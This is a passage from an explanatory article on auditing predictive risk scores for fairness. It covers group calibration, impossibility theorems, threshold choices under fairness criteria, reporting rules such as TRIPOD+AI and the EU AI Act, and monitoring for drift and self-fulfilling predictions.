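The new model ranked borrowers more accurately in every group, and it helped the groups with the least informative scores most. This finding is largely compatible with Blattner and Nelson's, although Albanesi and Vamossy present it as a contradiction. Blattner and Nelson showed that separate models and reweighting don't close the gap, but their models predicted default only about as well as the commercial score, so a better model could still narrow it. The new model still leaves a gap of about 0.03 between neighbourhoods and 0.05 between income groups.

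A more informative score doesn't benefit everyone in a group. Low-income people who later repaid rose about six percentiles in the new ranking, while those who defaulted tended to fall. In a smaller sample of people with mortgage records, where the researchers knew each person's race, Black and Hispanic borrowers dropped about one percentile relative to others.

### What the auditor should check

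The auditor should report the AUC and the resolution for each group, with intervals. An AUC calculated within a group doesn't measure how well the model ranks people from different groups against each other. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, propose a measure called xAUC for these comparisons. They trained a model on the COMPAS data and found a slightly higher AUC for black defendants (0.74) than for white defendants (0.70). But the model ranked a black defendant who didn't reoffend as lower risk than a white defendant who did only 60 percent of the time. With the races reversed, it ranked the defendant who didn't reoffend as lower risk 81 percent of the time.

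Kallus and Zhou treat a large difference of this kind as a sign that one group is at a disadvantage. It does show which group ranking errors harm more, but it can arise even when everyone's score equals their true risk. This happens in the example of two groups with base rates of 0.30 and 0.70, where the corresponding figures are 35 and 94 percent. The auditor therefore shouldn't take the difference as evidence that the model could be better.

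Adding variables is a more direct test. The auditor refits the model with information the developer left out, then reports how much each group's resolution improves on new data and how many people cross the threshold. In the redlining example, when credit histories are added, 20 black applicants and 5 white applicants gain loans, while 5 black applicants and 20 white applicants lose them.

The developer should have to explain why it left out any variable that makes a large difference. The law may forbid using the variable, or it may be expensive to collect. The variable may also predict only the recorded outcome. For example, living in a heavily policed neighbourhood predicts arrests better than it predicts crimes. In that case, the higher resolution would not justify including the variable.

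### Why the figures may differ

A lower AUC or resolution doesn't by itself show that the developer did anything wrong. Petersen, Holm and colleagues distinguish between errors that a better model or more training data could remove and errors that would remain even in the best possible prediction from the same variables. They cite research on chest X-rays in which a model trained only on women still detected some diseases less well in women than in men. Breast tissue can obscure part of the image, so training on more women's X-rays may not close the gap.

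The auditor can test whether more data would help by adding training records in stages and checking whether predictions for the group keep improving. If they stop improving, the developer probably needs a different model or better variables. The recorded outcomes may also contain errors. Random mistakes in diagnoses, for example, make a model look less accurate than it is, and if they are more common in one group, the comparison between groups will be wrong.

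Risk may also vary more within one group than within another. Suppose half of a group's members each have a risk of 0.25 and the other half each have a risk of 0.35. A perfect score for this group would have an AUC of only 0.56, compared with 0.74 for the defendants with risks of 0.10 and 0.50, although both groups have a base rate of 0.30. A developer could raise this AUC only by finding information that separates people further.

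Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting the people in the test data so that each group has the same mix of recorded characteristics, then comparing the groups again. If outcomes are harder to predict for older patients and the women in the data are older than the men, weighting by age might remove a difference between men and women. But a gap explained this way can still be harmful. Weighting by the amount of credit history would remove part of the gap between minority and other applicants, yet scores would still be less informative for people with little history. Blattner and Nelson point out that the problem can perpetuate itself, because people who can't get credit now will have less credit history later.

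A lender can sometimes break this cycle by collecting more information about the people it knows least about. In the redlining example, an applicant from the south has a one in four chance of being a borrower on whom the bank would gain 60, so it would be worth spending up to 15 per applicant to identify these borrowers.

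## Setting thresholds and applying fairness criteria

Once the scores are calibrated and reasonably informative, someone still has to decide how to act on them. Even with perfect probabilities, a single threshold for everyone usually produces different error rates in different groups, and equalising one error rate tends to widen the gap between groups in another.

Suppose a college scores applicants to a training course on their chance of completing it. The college values each completion at 1, each dropout at −1 and each rejection at 0. Admitting someone whose chance of completing is p is worth 2p − 1 on average, so the threshold is 0.5. A thousand people apply from each of two groups, and the scores are calibrated in both.

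| Score | Value of admitting one applicant | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 500 | 800 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 250 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 250 | 50 |
| Would complete the course | | 475 | 295 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the college admits 500 people from group A and 200 from group B. The true positive rate is the share admitted among those who would complete the course. The false positive rate is the share admitted among those who would drop out.

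| | A, threshold 0.5 | B, threshold 0.5 | A, threshold 0.7 | B, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 79% | 46% | 47% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| Completion rate among those admitted | 75% | 67.5% | 90% | 90% |
| Completion rate among those refused, had they been admitted | 20% | 20% | 33% | 26% |

Among applicants who would complete the course, those in group A are much more likely to get in than those in group B. This is because more than half of the group B applicants who would complete it (160 of 295) have a score of 0.2, and the college can't distinguish them from the 640 people with the same score who would drop out.

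The gap in false positive rates also depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.7 narrows the gap from 15 percentage points to 4 without changing anyone's score.

### Why the gaps can't all be closed

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can meet three conditions at once only if the model predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are that the scores are calibrated within groups, that people who have the outcome have the same average score in each group, and that people who don't have the outcome also have the same average score in each group. Scores can nearly meet all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it limits human judges as much as software.

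*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) proves that in any calibrated group, the total score of the people without the outcome equals the total amount by which the scores of the people with it fall short of 1. If n people have a calibrated score of s, then n(1 − s) of them don't have the outcome, and their scores add up to ns(1 − s). The other ns people do have it, and their scores fall short of 1 by the same total, ns(1 − s). Adding up these equal totals across all scores gives the result for the whole group.

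In group A, the scores of the 525 future dropouts total 162.5, an average of 0.31. The shortfalls of the 475 future completers also total 162.5, an average of 0.34. In group B, both totals are 168.5, and the averages are 0.24 and 0.57. Because the two totals within each group are equal, the ratio between its averages depends only on its base rate. If the base rates differ, the groups can match on both averages only if all the averages are zero, which means perfect prediction.

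*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* extends the theorem to scores that meet the conditions only partly. It requires the scores to be calibrated for the population as a whole, but not within each group. The identity is

w₁b₁ + w₀b₀ + c = MSE × [P(A | Y = 1) − P(A | Y = 0)],

where

- b₁ is group A's average score minus group B's, among people with the outcome
- b₀ is the same difference among people without the outcome
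- c is a weighted sum, over all scores, of the difference between the groups' outcome rates at the same score
- MSE is the mean squared error, also known as the Brier score.

The weight w₁ is the share of the population with the outcome, multiplied by group A's share of those people and by group B's share. The weight w₀ is the same product for people without the outcome. A difference within either set of people therefore counts for more when that set is large and both groups are well represented in it.

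For the college, b₁ is 0.229, w₁ is 0.091, b₀ is 0.071 and w₀ is 0.150. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so c is zero. With unrounded inputs, the left side is 0.02084 + 0.01061, or about 0.0315. On the right side, the mean squared error is 0.1655. Group A makes up 61.7 percent of the future completers and 42.7 percent of the future dropouts, a difference of 0.190. Multiplying this difference by the mean squared error again gives about 0.0315.

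The proof starts from the covariance between group membership and the outcome, which measures how strongly the two go together. The part of this covariance that remains among people with the same score is c. When the scores are calibrated overall, the rest equals the covariance between group membership and the score. Splitting the latter covariance by outcome gives w₁b₁ + w₀b₀ and a remainder, which algebra turns into the right side of the identity.

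The gaps on the left can all be zero only if the error or the difference in base rates is zero, which is the impossibility theorem. Otherwise, changing the scores without changing their accuracy only moves the total from one term to another, and making them less accurate increases the total. A small total doesn't guarantee that every gap is small, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel.

*An Accounting Identity* reports experiments on COMPAS data that follow this pattern. As the models used more variables and became more accurate, the total fell. Standard fairness methods that reduced one gap tended to increase another and usually raised the total.

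The theorem doesn't always extend to outcomes that are amounts instead of events. Suppose people's incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model's only input is whether each person's income is above 0.5. It predicts 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. If one group makes up 10 percent of the lower half and 90 percent of the upper half, but within each half incomes are distributed the same way in both groups, the predictions are calibrated for both groups. People with the same income get the same prediction whatever their group. All the conditions hold, even though the predictions are imperfect and the groups' average incomes differ.

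### How a threshold breaks predictive parity

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* explains why decisions based on calibrated scores generally don't mean the same thing in both groups, even though the scores do and even if every score is the person's true probability. The completion rate among those admitted is the average of their scores. In group A, half the people admitted at a threshold of 0.5 have a score of 0.6 and half have 0.9, so the rate is 0.75. In group B, three-quarters have 0.6 and the rest have 0.9, so the rate is 0.675. At a threshold of 0.7, everyone admitted has 0.9, so the rates match, but they differ among those refused.

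The paper also describes a way to restore predictive parity. For each group, the method computes every pair of outcome rates, one among those selected and one among those refused, that some decision rule, possibly a randomized one, could produce. It then finds the pairs that both groups can reach and searches the edge of that set for the most valuable one.

For the college, the best pair of rates is 77.5 percent among those admitted and 25 percent among those refused. The college admits everyone with a score of 0.9 and holds a lottery for those with 0.6, in which the chance of admission is 5 in 7 for group A and 5 in 21 for group B. It now admits 429 people from group A and 86 from group B.

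Enforcing predictive parity in this example takes away more than half the places of the group that had fewer. The true positive rate falls from 79 to 70 percent in group A and from 46 to 23 percent in group B. Applicants with the same 0.6 chance of completing the course have a 71 percent or a 24 percent chance of getting in, depending on their group, so predictive parity does not guarantee equal treatment.

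On real data, requiring predictive parity can reduce accuracy only slightly. With American credit scores, the most accurate rule was right 88.2 percent of the time, and the best rule with predictive parity was right 86.8 percent of the time. Among people the most accurate rule predicted would repay, 91 percent of white people and 79 percent of black people did. The rule with predictive parity could not be a simple threshold for white applicants, so it would reject some of them while accepting white applicants with lower scores. With many groups, there may be no pair of rates that every group can reach.

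### The best rule under each criterion

Without a fairness requirement, the best rule is one threshold for everyone. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) credit Hardt and colleagues and Corbett-Davies and colleagues with showing that the best rule under independence is a separate threshold for each group. The same is true if only the true positive rates, or only the false positive rates, must be equal.

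The table shows the best the college can do under each requirement. Many applicants share a score, so a group's threshold may fall on one of the three scores. The college then draws lots among the group's applicants with that score.

| Requirement | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Value to the college |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 200 | 320 |
| Equal completion rates among those admitted | 500 | 100 | 300 |
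| Predictive parity | 429 | 86 | 283 |
| Equal true positive rates | 242 | 200 | 263 |
| Independence | 250 | 250 | 240 |
| Separation | 266 | 200 | 239 |

The requirements that reduce value to the college the least take the most places from group B. Equal true positive rates and separation take about half of group A's places and give group B no additional ones. Only independence gives group B more places, and all 50 go to people with a score of 0.2, of whom about 40 would drop out. Whether admission helps these people depends on how much dropping out harms them, which the college's valuation may not reflect.

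Separation requires both error rates to match across groups. With a separate threshold for each group, the college can achieve this here only by admitting about 105 people from group A and 73 from group B, unless it admits everyone or no one. This is worth about 128 to the college. It can get 239 if it doesn't use a simple threshold in group A, for example by admitting 193 of the 250 people who score 0.9 and 73 of the 250 who score 0.6. Every policy that achieves 239 rejects some people from group A who score 0.9 while admitting others with lower scores.

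Baumann and colleagues call this within-group unfairness. They show that if scores take every value between 0 and 1, the best rule under predictive parity causes it in every group but one.

Requiring equal outcome rates only among those selected can even lead a bank to reject the most reliable applicants in one group. In one of their simulations, a bank gains 7 from each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default, so its ordinary threshold is a repayment probability of 0.3. One group is a tenth the size of the other and has a higher base rate of repayment. The bank does best by setting an upper limit for the smaller group, which lowers the repayment rate among that group's successful applicants to match the larger group's. This costs the bank less than turning away many people from the larger group.

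The separation row is consistent with the impossibility theorem, even though the college uses calibrated scores and gets equal error rates, because the theorem applies to a single set of scores. *An Accounting Identity* cites work by Reich and Vijaykumar showing that a calibrated score can be compatible with equal error rates in the decisions based on it. The decisions then violate predictive parity. Under the college's separation rule, 82 percent of those admitted from group A complete the course, compared with 67.5 percent from group B.

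### Equalising errors by withholding information

A developer might want the scores themselves to be calibrated and also to have equal errors across groups. Pleiss and colleagues show that, unless prediction is perfect, calibrated scores can equalize at most one measure of error. The measure can be the average score of people without the outcome, the average amount by which the scores of people with the outcome fall below 1, or a weighted sum of the two.

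If the developer can't improve the scores of the group with larger errors, the only option is to make the other group's scores worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members of that other group with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, and no other calibrated method that meets the requirement makes fewer errors.

Suppose the college wants the sum of the two averages to be the same in both groups. The sum is 0.65 in group A and 0.81 in group B. To raise group A's sum to 0.81, the college has to replace the scores of 45.5 percent of group A's members with 0.475. That is below the threshold, so the college refuses about 228 people from group A whom it would otherwise have admitted, including 114 whose original score was 0.9. The course loses about 114 in value, and nobody in group B gains a place.

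Equalising either average alone is impossible in this example, because one group's scores would have to be worse than giving everyone the base rate. Pleiss and colleagues ran into the same problem with COMPAS when they tried to equalise the average scores of black and white defendants who did not reoffend. On census data, they could equalise one kind of error in predicting men's and women's incomes, but the gap in the other kind grew. The method did little harm only on a heart disease dataset, where the chosen measure was already almost equal for middle-aged and older people.

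In "On Fairness and Calibration", Pleiss et al. object to their own method of withholding predictive information at random, because it is hard to justify ignoring what is known about a patient or defendant. They conclude that the most meaningful change in the COMPAS case would be better predictions for black defendants, through more data or better variables.

### Why an auditor should check calibration first

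A gap in error rates between groups can have three causes. The scores may be miscalibrated, the groups may have different distributions of risk, or the threshold may fall where those distributions differ most. Only miscalibration is a fault in the probabilities, and the error rates alone are not enough to identify the cause.

Miscalibration can also hide a gap. Suppose the college's model gives a score of 0.45 to the 250 people in group A whose true chance is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the college refuses them all.

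| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, correct scores | 79% | 46% |
| False positive rate, correct scores | 24% | 9% |
| True positive rate, group A's scores too low | 47% | 46% |
| False positive rate, group A's scores too low | 5% | 9% |

An auditor who looked only at error rates would prefer the faulty model. But under that model, the college refuses people from group A while admitting people from group B who are equally likely to complete the course. A calibration check would reveal the problem, because 150 of the 250 people with a score of 0.45 would complete the course, whereas that score implies about 113.

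The remedies also differ. If the scores are miscalibrated, the developer can recalibrate them. If the risk distributions differ, recalibration doesn't help, and the developer needs better information about the applicants. If the problem is the threshold, the decision-maker has to reconsider how bad each kind of error is. A decision-maker who adjusts thresholds before the developer corrects miscalibrated scores will have to adjust them again afterward.

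The decision-maker also needs calibrated scores to work out what losses a fairness criterion causes and who bears them, as in the table of best rules.

### Experiments with statins

Pfohl and colleagues tested whether building fairness into a model's training leads to better decisions than training an ordinary model and then working on its calibration and thresholds. Their models used insurance records to predict the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or fatal heart disease. The patients were Americans aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin prescriptions.

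Clinical guidelines put the boundaries between risk categories at 7.5 and 20 percent. The researchers assumed that a statin cuts anyone's risk by 27.5 percent, so it would lower a 7.5 percent risk by about two percentage points. A doctor who starts treatment at that level in effect counts the drug's burden as equal to two points of risk. The researchers measured each model's net benefit, which is the reduction in heart attacks and strokes minus this burden.

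Researchers tried training a separate model for each group, penalising differences in performance between groups, and focusing on whichever group had the worst results. None of these methods consistently beat an ordinary model trained on everyone. Some did slightly better for particular groups, but only because they were better calibrated near the threshold. Once the researchers adjusted the thresholds to allow for miscalibration, no method beat the ordinary model for any group.

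In the same study, a strong penalty on unequal error rates during training made the error rates more equal, but it also pulled everyone's score towards the average, so the model overstated low risks and understated high ones. Net benefit fell in every racial and ethnic group. Most of the loss came from miscalibration rather than worse ranking. Adjusting the thresholds recovered much of it, but the gaps in error rates then returned and were at least as large as the ordinary model's.

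A mild penalty, by contrast, improved calibration with little or no loss of net benefit. The ordinary model had somewhat overstated risk in every group, which Pfohl and colleagues take as a warning that ordinary training doesn't guarantee calibrated scores.

These experiments support checking calibration before error rates, but they come from one dataset and one kind of decision. They also assume that patients with the same risk gain equally from treatment, whatever their group, and that a clinic can treat everyone above the threshold. A clinic with too few places can't use its preferred threshold, and some groups may then lose more than others even when the scores are calibrated.

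### Better calibration without smaller gaps

Recalibrating each group's scores doesn't reliably make error rates more equal. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested an auditing procedure on three simulated patient populations for each of 16 diseases. It compared patients by type of health insurance and recorded the largest gap between any two groups in either the true or the false positive rate.

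| | Average largest gap in error rates | Runs in which the gap shrank | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.51 | | 0.064 |
| Platt scaling for each group | 0.52 | 19 of 48 | 0.058 |
| Platt scaling, then a threshold for each group | 0.22 | 48 of 48 | 0.058 |

Roy and colleagues conclude that better calibration is no evidence of greater fairness, which they define as more equal error rates. The theorem gives little reason to expect otherwise, since even perfect calibration leaves gaps in error rates when base rates differ. The thresholds narrowed the gap because the researchers chose them to do so, while keeping at least 96 percent of the original model's accuracy. The data are synthetic, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about real hospitals.

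The procedure recalibrates first and then sets thresholds, as recommended here. But an institution that stops after recalibration shouldn't claim to have equalised people's chances of a wrong decision.

### The case for starting with error rates

Applicants who would complete the course but are rejected have a serious complaint, and calibrated scores don't answer it. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point about people wrongly rated as high risk. If these people have higher average scores in one group than in another, those in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores." *An Accounting Identity* describes the underlying principle as treating people alike when they are alike in the respect that matters to the decision.

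When the college makes its decision, nobody knows who will complete the course, so the college can treat people alike only on the basis of what it does know. But it is partly responsible for how much it knows, and a large gap in error rates can be a reason to find out more.

Suppose an entrance test could split the applicants who score 0.2 into one fifth with a 0.8 chance of completing the course and four fifths with a 0.05 chance. The college would then admit another 100 people from group A and 160 from group B. The true positive rates would rise to 96 percent for group A and 89 percent for group B, cutting the gap from 33 points to 7, and the total in the accounting identity would fall from 0.0315 to 0.0203. The gap in false positive rates would remain about 14 points. Adjusting the original scores could not help both groups in this way.

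Roy and colleagues argue that what to measure first should depend on the decision. Doctors may read a predicted risk of death as a number when they discuss treatment with a family, so its calibration matters most. A sepsis alarm, by contrast, either goes off or doesn't. They cite research in which each hour's delay in effective treatment for septic shock lowered survival by about 7.6 percentage points on average. If an alarm misses far more cases in one group, a hospital should find out as soon as possible, without waiting for a full calibration audit. It will still need the calibration curves to decide whether to correct the scores, change the threshold or collect different measurements.

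Missed-case rates are also hard to measure in small groups, because they are calculated only from people who have the condition. In the simulations, the largest gap between age groups averaged 0.11, but the smallest age group had so few cases that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.33 or more. Finding no significant difference by age would therefore be very weak evidence that the groups had similar rates.

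Checking calibration and setting the threshold don't follow a strict order, because the tolerance for calibration errors depends on the threshold. The auditor needs at least a provisional threshold from the start, and has to check calibration again if the decision-maker later changes the threshold substantially.

### The case for building fairness into training

Equalising error rates after training usually means treating people with the same score differently according to their group. To do this, the college has to know each applicant's group and be willing to use it openly. Roy and colleagues note that group-specific thresholds therefore need legal and ethical oversight, and in some settings the law may forbid them.

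A developer can instead use group membership only during training, so that the finished model applies the same formula to everyone. Hester and colleagues did this when they refitted the PATTERN prison tool to reduce differences in calibration. Pfohl and colleagues argue that, with limited data, training methods are well suited to finding the smallest loss of performance for a given gain in fairness, and that the developer can vary the strength of the penalty for unfairness instead of imposing strict equality.

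The disadvantage is that the compromise becomes part of the score. If the college trained its model to equalise error rates at a threshold of 0.5 and later raised the threshold, it would have to retrain the model. A user who didn't know about the penalty might also mistake the scores for ordinary probabilities. The developer should therefore publish a calibration curve for each group with any model trained this way, so that users can convert its scores back into probabilities.

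## Reporting the audit and repeating it during use

A bank that buys a credit model usually relies on an audit that someone else did on other companies' customers. To judge whether the results apply to its own applicants, the bank needs to know exactly what the auditor checked.

| What the report should contain | Example for a bank |
|---|---|
| Outcome, time span and assumed action | Repayment within two years, if the bank makes the loan |
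| Population and dates | A random sample of online applicants from January to June 2024, who all received loans, with outcomes up to June 2026 |
| Groups | Sex, ethnicity, three age bands and their combinations, with the number of people and defaults in each |
| Calibration | A curve for each group with 95 percent intervals, and the tolerance that the auditor set in advance |
| Corrections | Platt scaling for applicants under 25, based on loans from 2023 |
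| Usable thresholds | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Open questions | Too few applicants over 70 to judge |

A threshold is usable if every group's scores are within the tolerance at that point. If men's scores are within the tolerance from 0.80 to 0.94 and women's from 0.85 to 0.97, a single threshold can be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.94. If the bank later raises its interest rate and its threshold falls to 0.82, the threshold will be outside the women's range. A bank that wants to apply a fairness criterion also needs the distribution of scores in each group, which Scantamburlo and colleagues list as a deliverable.

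### What guidelines and laws require

In medicine, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item reporting checklist for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or a patient's future health. Under the checklist, researchers should define the outcome and its time horizon, and state whether they assessed it in the same way across sociodemographic groups. They should also report the dates of the data, the treatments patients received, the reasons for any threshold, and any recalibration, whether overall or for particular groups.

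Under the checklist, studies should report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. But it mentions calibration only as an example of a performance measure, so a study could comply with the wording by reporting the AUC for each group and calibration only for everyone together. The shorter checklist for abstracts doesn't mention subgroups.

TRIPOD+AI covers only how researchers report a study. Collins and colleagues refer readers who want to judge a study's quality to a separate tool, PROBAST, and its successor PROBAST+AI, which appeared in 2025.

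The European Union's AI Act covers many more uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications among the high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider of a high-risk system must tell users how accurate the system is, which metrics were used to measure its accuracy and, "when appropriate", how it performs for specific groups. The article does not mention calibration or any fairness ratio.

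These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

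The same regulation makes it easier to audit by group. It allows companies that build or use AI systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. This protects people's privacy, but a company that wants to repeat the audit two years later may have to collect the data again.

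Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent audit from the past year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the tool produces scores, the auditor can instead use the share of each group that scores above the median. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations, and sets no minimum ratio.

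These ratios can improve when the scores become less accurate. In the college example, correct scores give a ratio of 0.40 (200 people admitted from group B and 500 from group A). With the faulty model that understates group A's chances, the college admits 250 people from that group, and the ratio rises to 0.80. American agencies often use four-fifths as a rule-of-thumb minimum for hiring, so the faulty model would barely meet it. The ratio based on the median would be 0.40 in both cases, so it would not reveal the error.

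| | Status in December 2026 | Results by group | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Guidance for researchers since 2024 | For key subgroups, with intervals | A suggested measure |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Applies to hiring and credit from December 2027 | "When appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| Local Law 144 | In force | Selection or scoring rates | Not required |

None of the three explicitly requires calibration by group, so a decision-maker who needs it has to ask for it.

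### Why calibration decays

A model that passes its audit can fail the same audit a year later, even if no one has changed the model. For example, PATTERN's miscalibration between Black and white men grew over successive years of prison releases.

New kinds of people may start to apply. Suppose a lender's customers have mostly been in their forties, an age at which having only one credit account is a warning sign. The lender then advertises to students, most of whom have only one account because they are young. Their scores will be too low, but the average for all applicants will barely move at first because so few of them are students.

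The base rate may also change. If people with a disease have the same symptoms as before, and so do people without it, Flores and colleagues show that a simple adjustment is enough. If the disease's prevalence changes from π₀ to π, a score s becomes a new probability q:

q / (1 − q) = s / (1 − s) × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

Suppose a clinic's flu model is calibrated while 10 percent of patients have flu, and that share rises to 30 percent in winter. The formula multiplies every patient's odds by about 3.9, so a score of 0.20 now means a 49 percent chance of flu. If the outbreak affects only one neighbourhood, the clinic should adjust only the scores of patients from there.

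A change in flu prevalence also affects which scores the auditor has to check. If the clinic treats anyone whose chance of flu is above 50 percent, treatment starts at a printed score of 0.50 at the lower prevalence and about 0.21 at the higher one. The scores therefore need to be calibrated everywhere between those two scores.

The adjustment wouldn't work for a bank in a recession, because new defaulters would look more like reliable borrowers than earlier defaulters did. The bank would need new data on how often people with each score repay.

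### Predictions that change the outcome

Calibration can also fail because people act on the scores. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) reviews research on this problem. Once people start using a model, the distribution of the data depends on the model's parameters, and the parameters that fitted the old data best are probably no longer the best for the new data. The usual response is to retrain the model, but as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, the new training data come from an environment the old model has already influenced.

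van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients whom a model expects to live longest. Those are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helps most.

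Suppose there are a hundred patients of each kind, and radiotherapy makes no difference to survival for those with slow-growing tumours.

| | Score | Alive after six months, before the model | Alive after six months, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 0.60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 0.40 | 40 | 20 |

Twenty more people die, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two kinds of patient now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude the model had improved.

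A calibration check would find the problem, since only 20 percent of patients with a score of 0.40 now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in this simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if using it doesn't change outcomes. Each kind of patient has their own score, and if that score matches their survival rate under both the old policy and the new one, the rate can't have changed.

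They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. This conclusion doesn't hold for decisions in general, because many decisions don't affect the predicted outcome in the people whose outcomes the auditor sees. For example, a bank can use a calibrated score to refuse risky applicants while the customers it accepts repay at the predicted rates.

The proof also doesn't cover models that give different kinds of patient the same score. Suppose 50 women and 50 men all have a score of 0.40, and the hospital stops treating them. Survival falls from 40 to 30 percent among the women and rises from 40 to 50 percent among the men, who had suffered more from side effects. Forty of the hundred still survive, so the score is still calibrated overall, but a check by sex would reveal that five more women have died.

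Recalibration can hide the harm. If the developer lowers the score for fast-growing tumours from 0.40 to 0.20 to match the new survival rate, the hospital still withholds radiotherapy, and the next audit finds nothing wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) calls predictions performatively calibrated when they match the outcomes that result from their own use, as the corrected scores do.

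Successful treatment causes the opposite problem by making scores look too high. Suppose a group of patients has a 20 percent risk of a heart attack or stroke without a statin, and the drug cuts that risk by 27.5 percent, as Pfohl and colleagues assumed. If doctors treat everyone in the group because their score is 0.20, only 14.5 percent will have a heart attack or stroke. If the developer then lowers the score to 0.145 and doctors treat only patients with scores above 0.15, they will stop prescribing the drug to this group and the rate will return to 20 percent. No single score can match the rate that results from using it, because the rate is 14.5 percent if the score is above 0.15 and 20 percent if it is below.

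A developer could still match the average by randomising. If ten of every eleven patients get a score just above 0.15 and the other gets a score just below it, the average score and the event rate are both about 15 percent, but one patient in eleven goes untreated for no medical reason. Jessica similarly objects to methods that achieve calibration by adding noise, and she distinguishes calibrating this way from making good decisions about individuals.

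An auditor who finds that calibration has changed should therefore find out how treatment has changed before correcting anything. If the score is supposed to be the risk without treatment, the auditor should compare it with the estimated risk without treatment, as in the child-welfare example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial in which the hospital randomly chooses which caregivers can see the scores, then compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier but less reliable, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

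Without such evidence, a mistaken belief can last for years. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10 percent. If the model's predictions for stem-cell transplant patients fall below that threshold, they no longer get ECMO, and their survival may fall further. Even if the technology improves enough to save them, the hospital will have no data showing it.

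*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. When a patient dies because doctors withdrew treatment, nobody can tell whether the patient would have died even with treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Those patients are useful evidence, but doctors probably chose them because they looked stronger than their records suggested.

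### Monitoring each group

Between full audits, a hospital can check outcomes as they arrive. Statisticians often use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small pieces of evidence until they are strong enough to justify an alarm. To detect a doubling of the odds in a group, the hospital keeps a running total C, starting at zero. For each patient with score s, it calculates

new C = max(0, old C + w),

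where w = ln 2 − ln(1 + s) if the patient has the outcome and w = −ln(1 + s) if not. This is the logarithm of how much more likely the result would be if the odds had doubled than if the score were right. The total never falls below zero, so a long period of good calibration can't cancel out a recent problem.

For patients with a score of 0.20, each patient who has the outcome adds about 0.51 to the total, and each patient who doesn't subtracts about 0.18. If 20 percent have the outcome, the average change is slightly below zero and the total stays low. If the odds double, 33 percent have the outcome and the total tends to rise by about 0.05 per patient. With an alarm level of 4, the hospital would detect the change after about 70 patients on average and would have a false alarm roughly once in 1,600 patients. A lower level would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. The hospital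 can keep a second total to detect scores that are too high.

Each group needs its own total, so detection is slow for small groups. Suppose the hospital scores 18 patients a week from a majority group and 2 from a minority group, and the outcome is death within six months.

| | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Time to score 70 patients | 4 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Wait for the last outcome | 26 weeks | 26 weeks |
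| Total | 30 weeks | 61 weeks |

By the time the alarm goes off, the hospital will have given wrong scores to about 120 people from the minority group. It could lower the alarm level for that group and accept more false alarms. Overlapping groups also add false alarms. If every patient belongs to four monitored groups, the hospital should expect a false alarm about every 400 patients.

The hospital can reduce the wait by also tracking an earlier outcome, such as death within 30 days, if the developer has published how often it should occur at each score. It can also watch for changes in the scores, which doesn't require outcome data. If the average score for one group suddenly drops, the cause may be a new kind of patient or a change in how a laboratory reports its results. But this check can't detect a change in how often the outcome occurs among patients with the same score.

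After an alarm, the auditor should look for data errors and changes in treatment before recalibrating. If the alarm persists, the group needs a full audit, and the decision-maker may have to stop using the score for that group until the audit is complete.

### How people use the scores

Most of the argument so far assumes that people follow the scores, but judges and doctors often have information that the model lacks. Jessica points out that calibration guarantees good decisions only for someone who knows nothing beyond the prediction.

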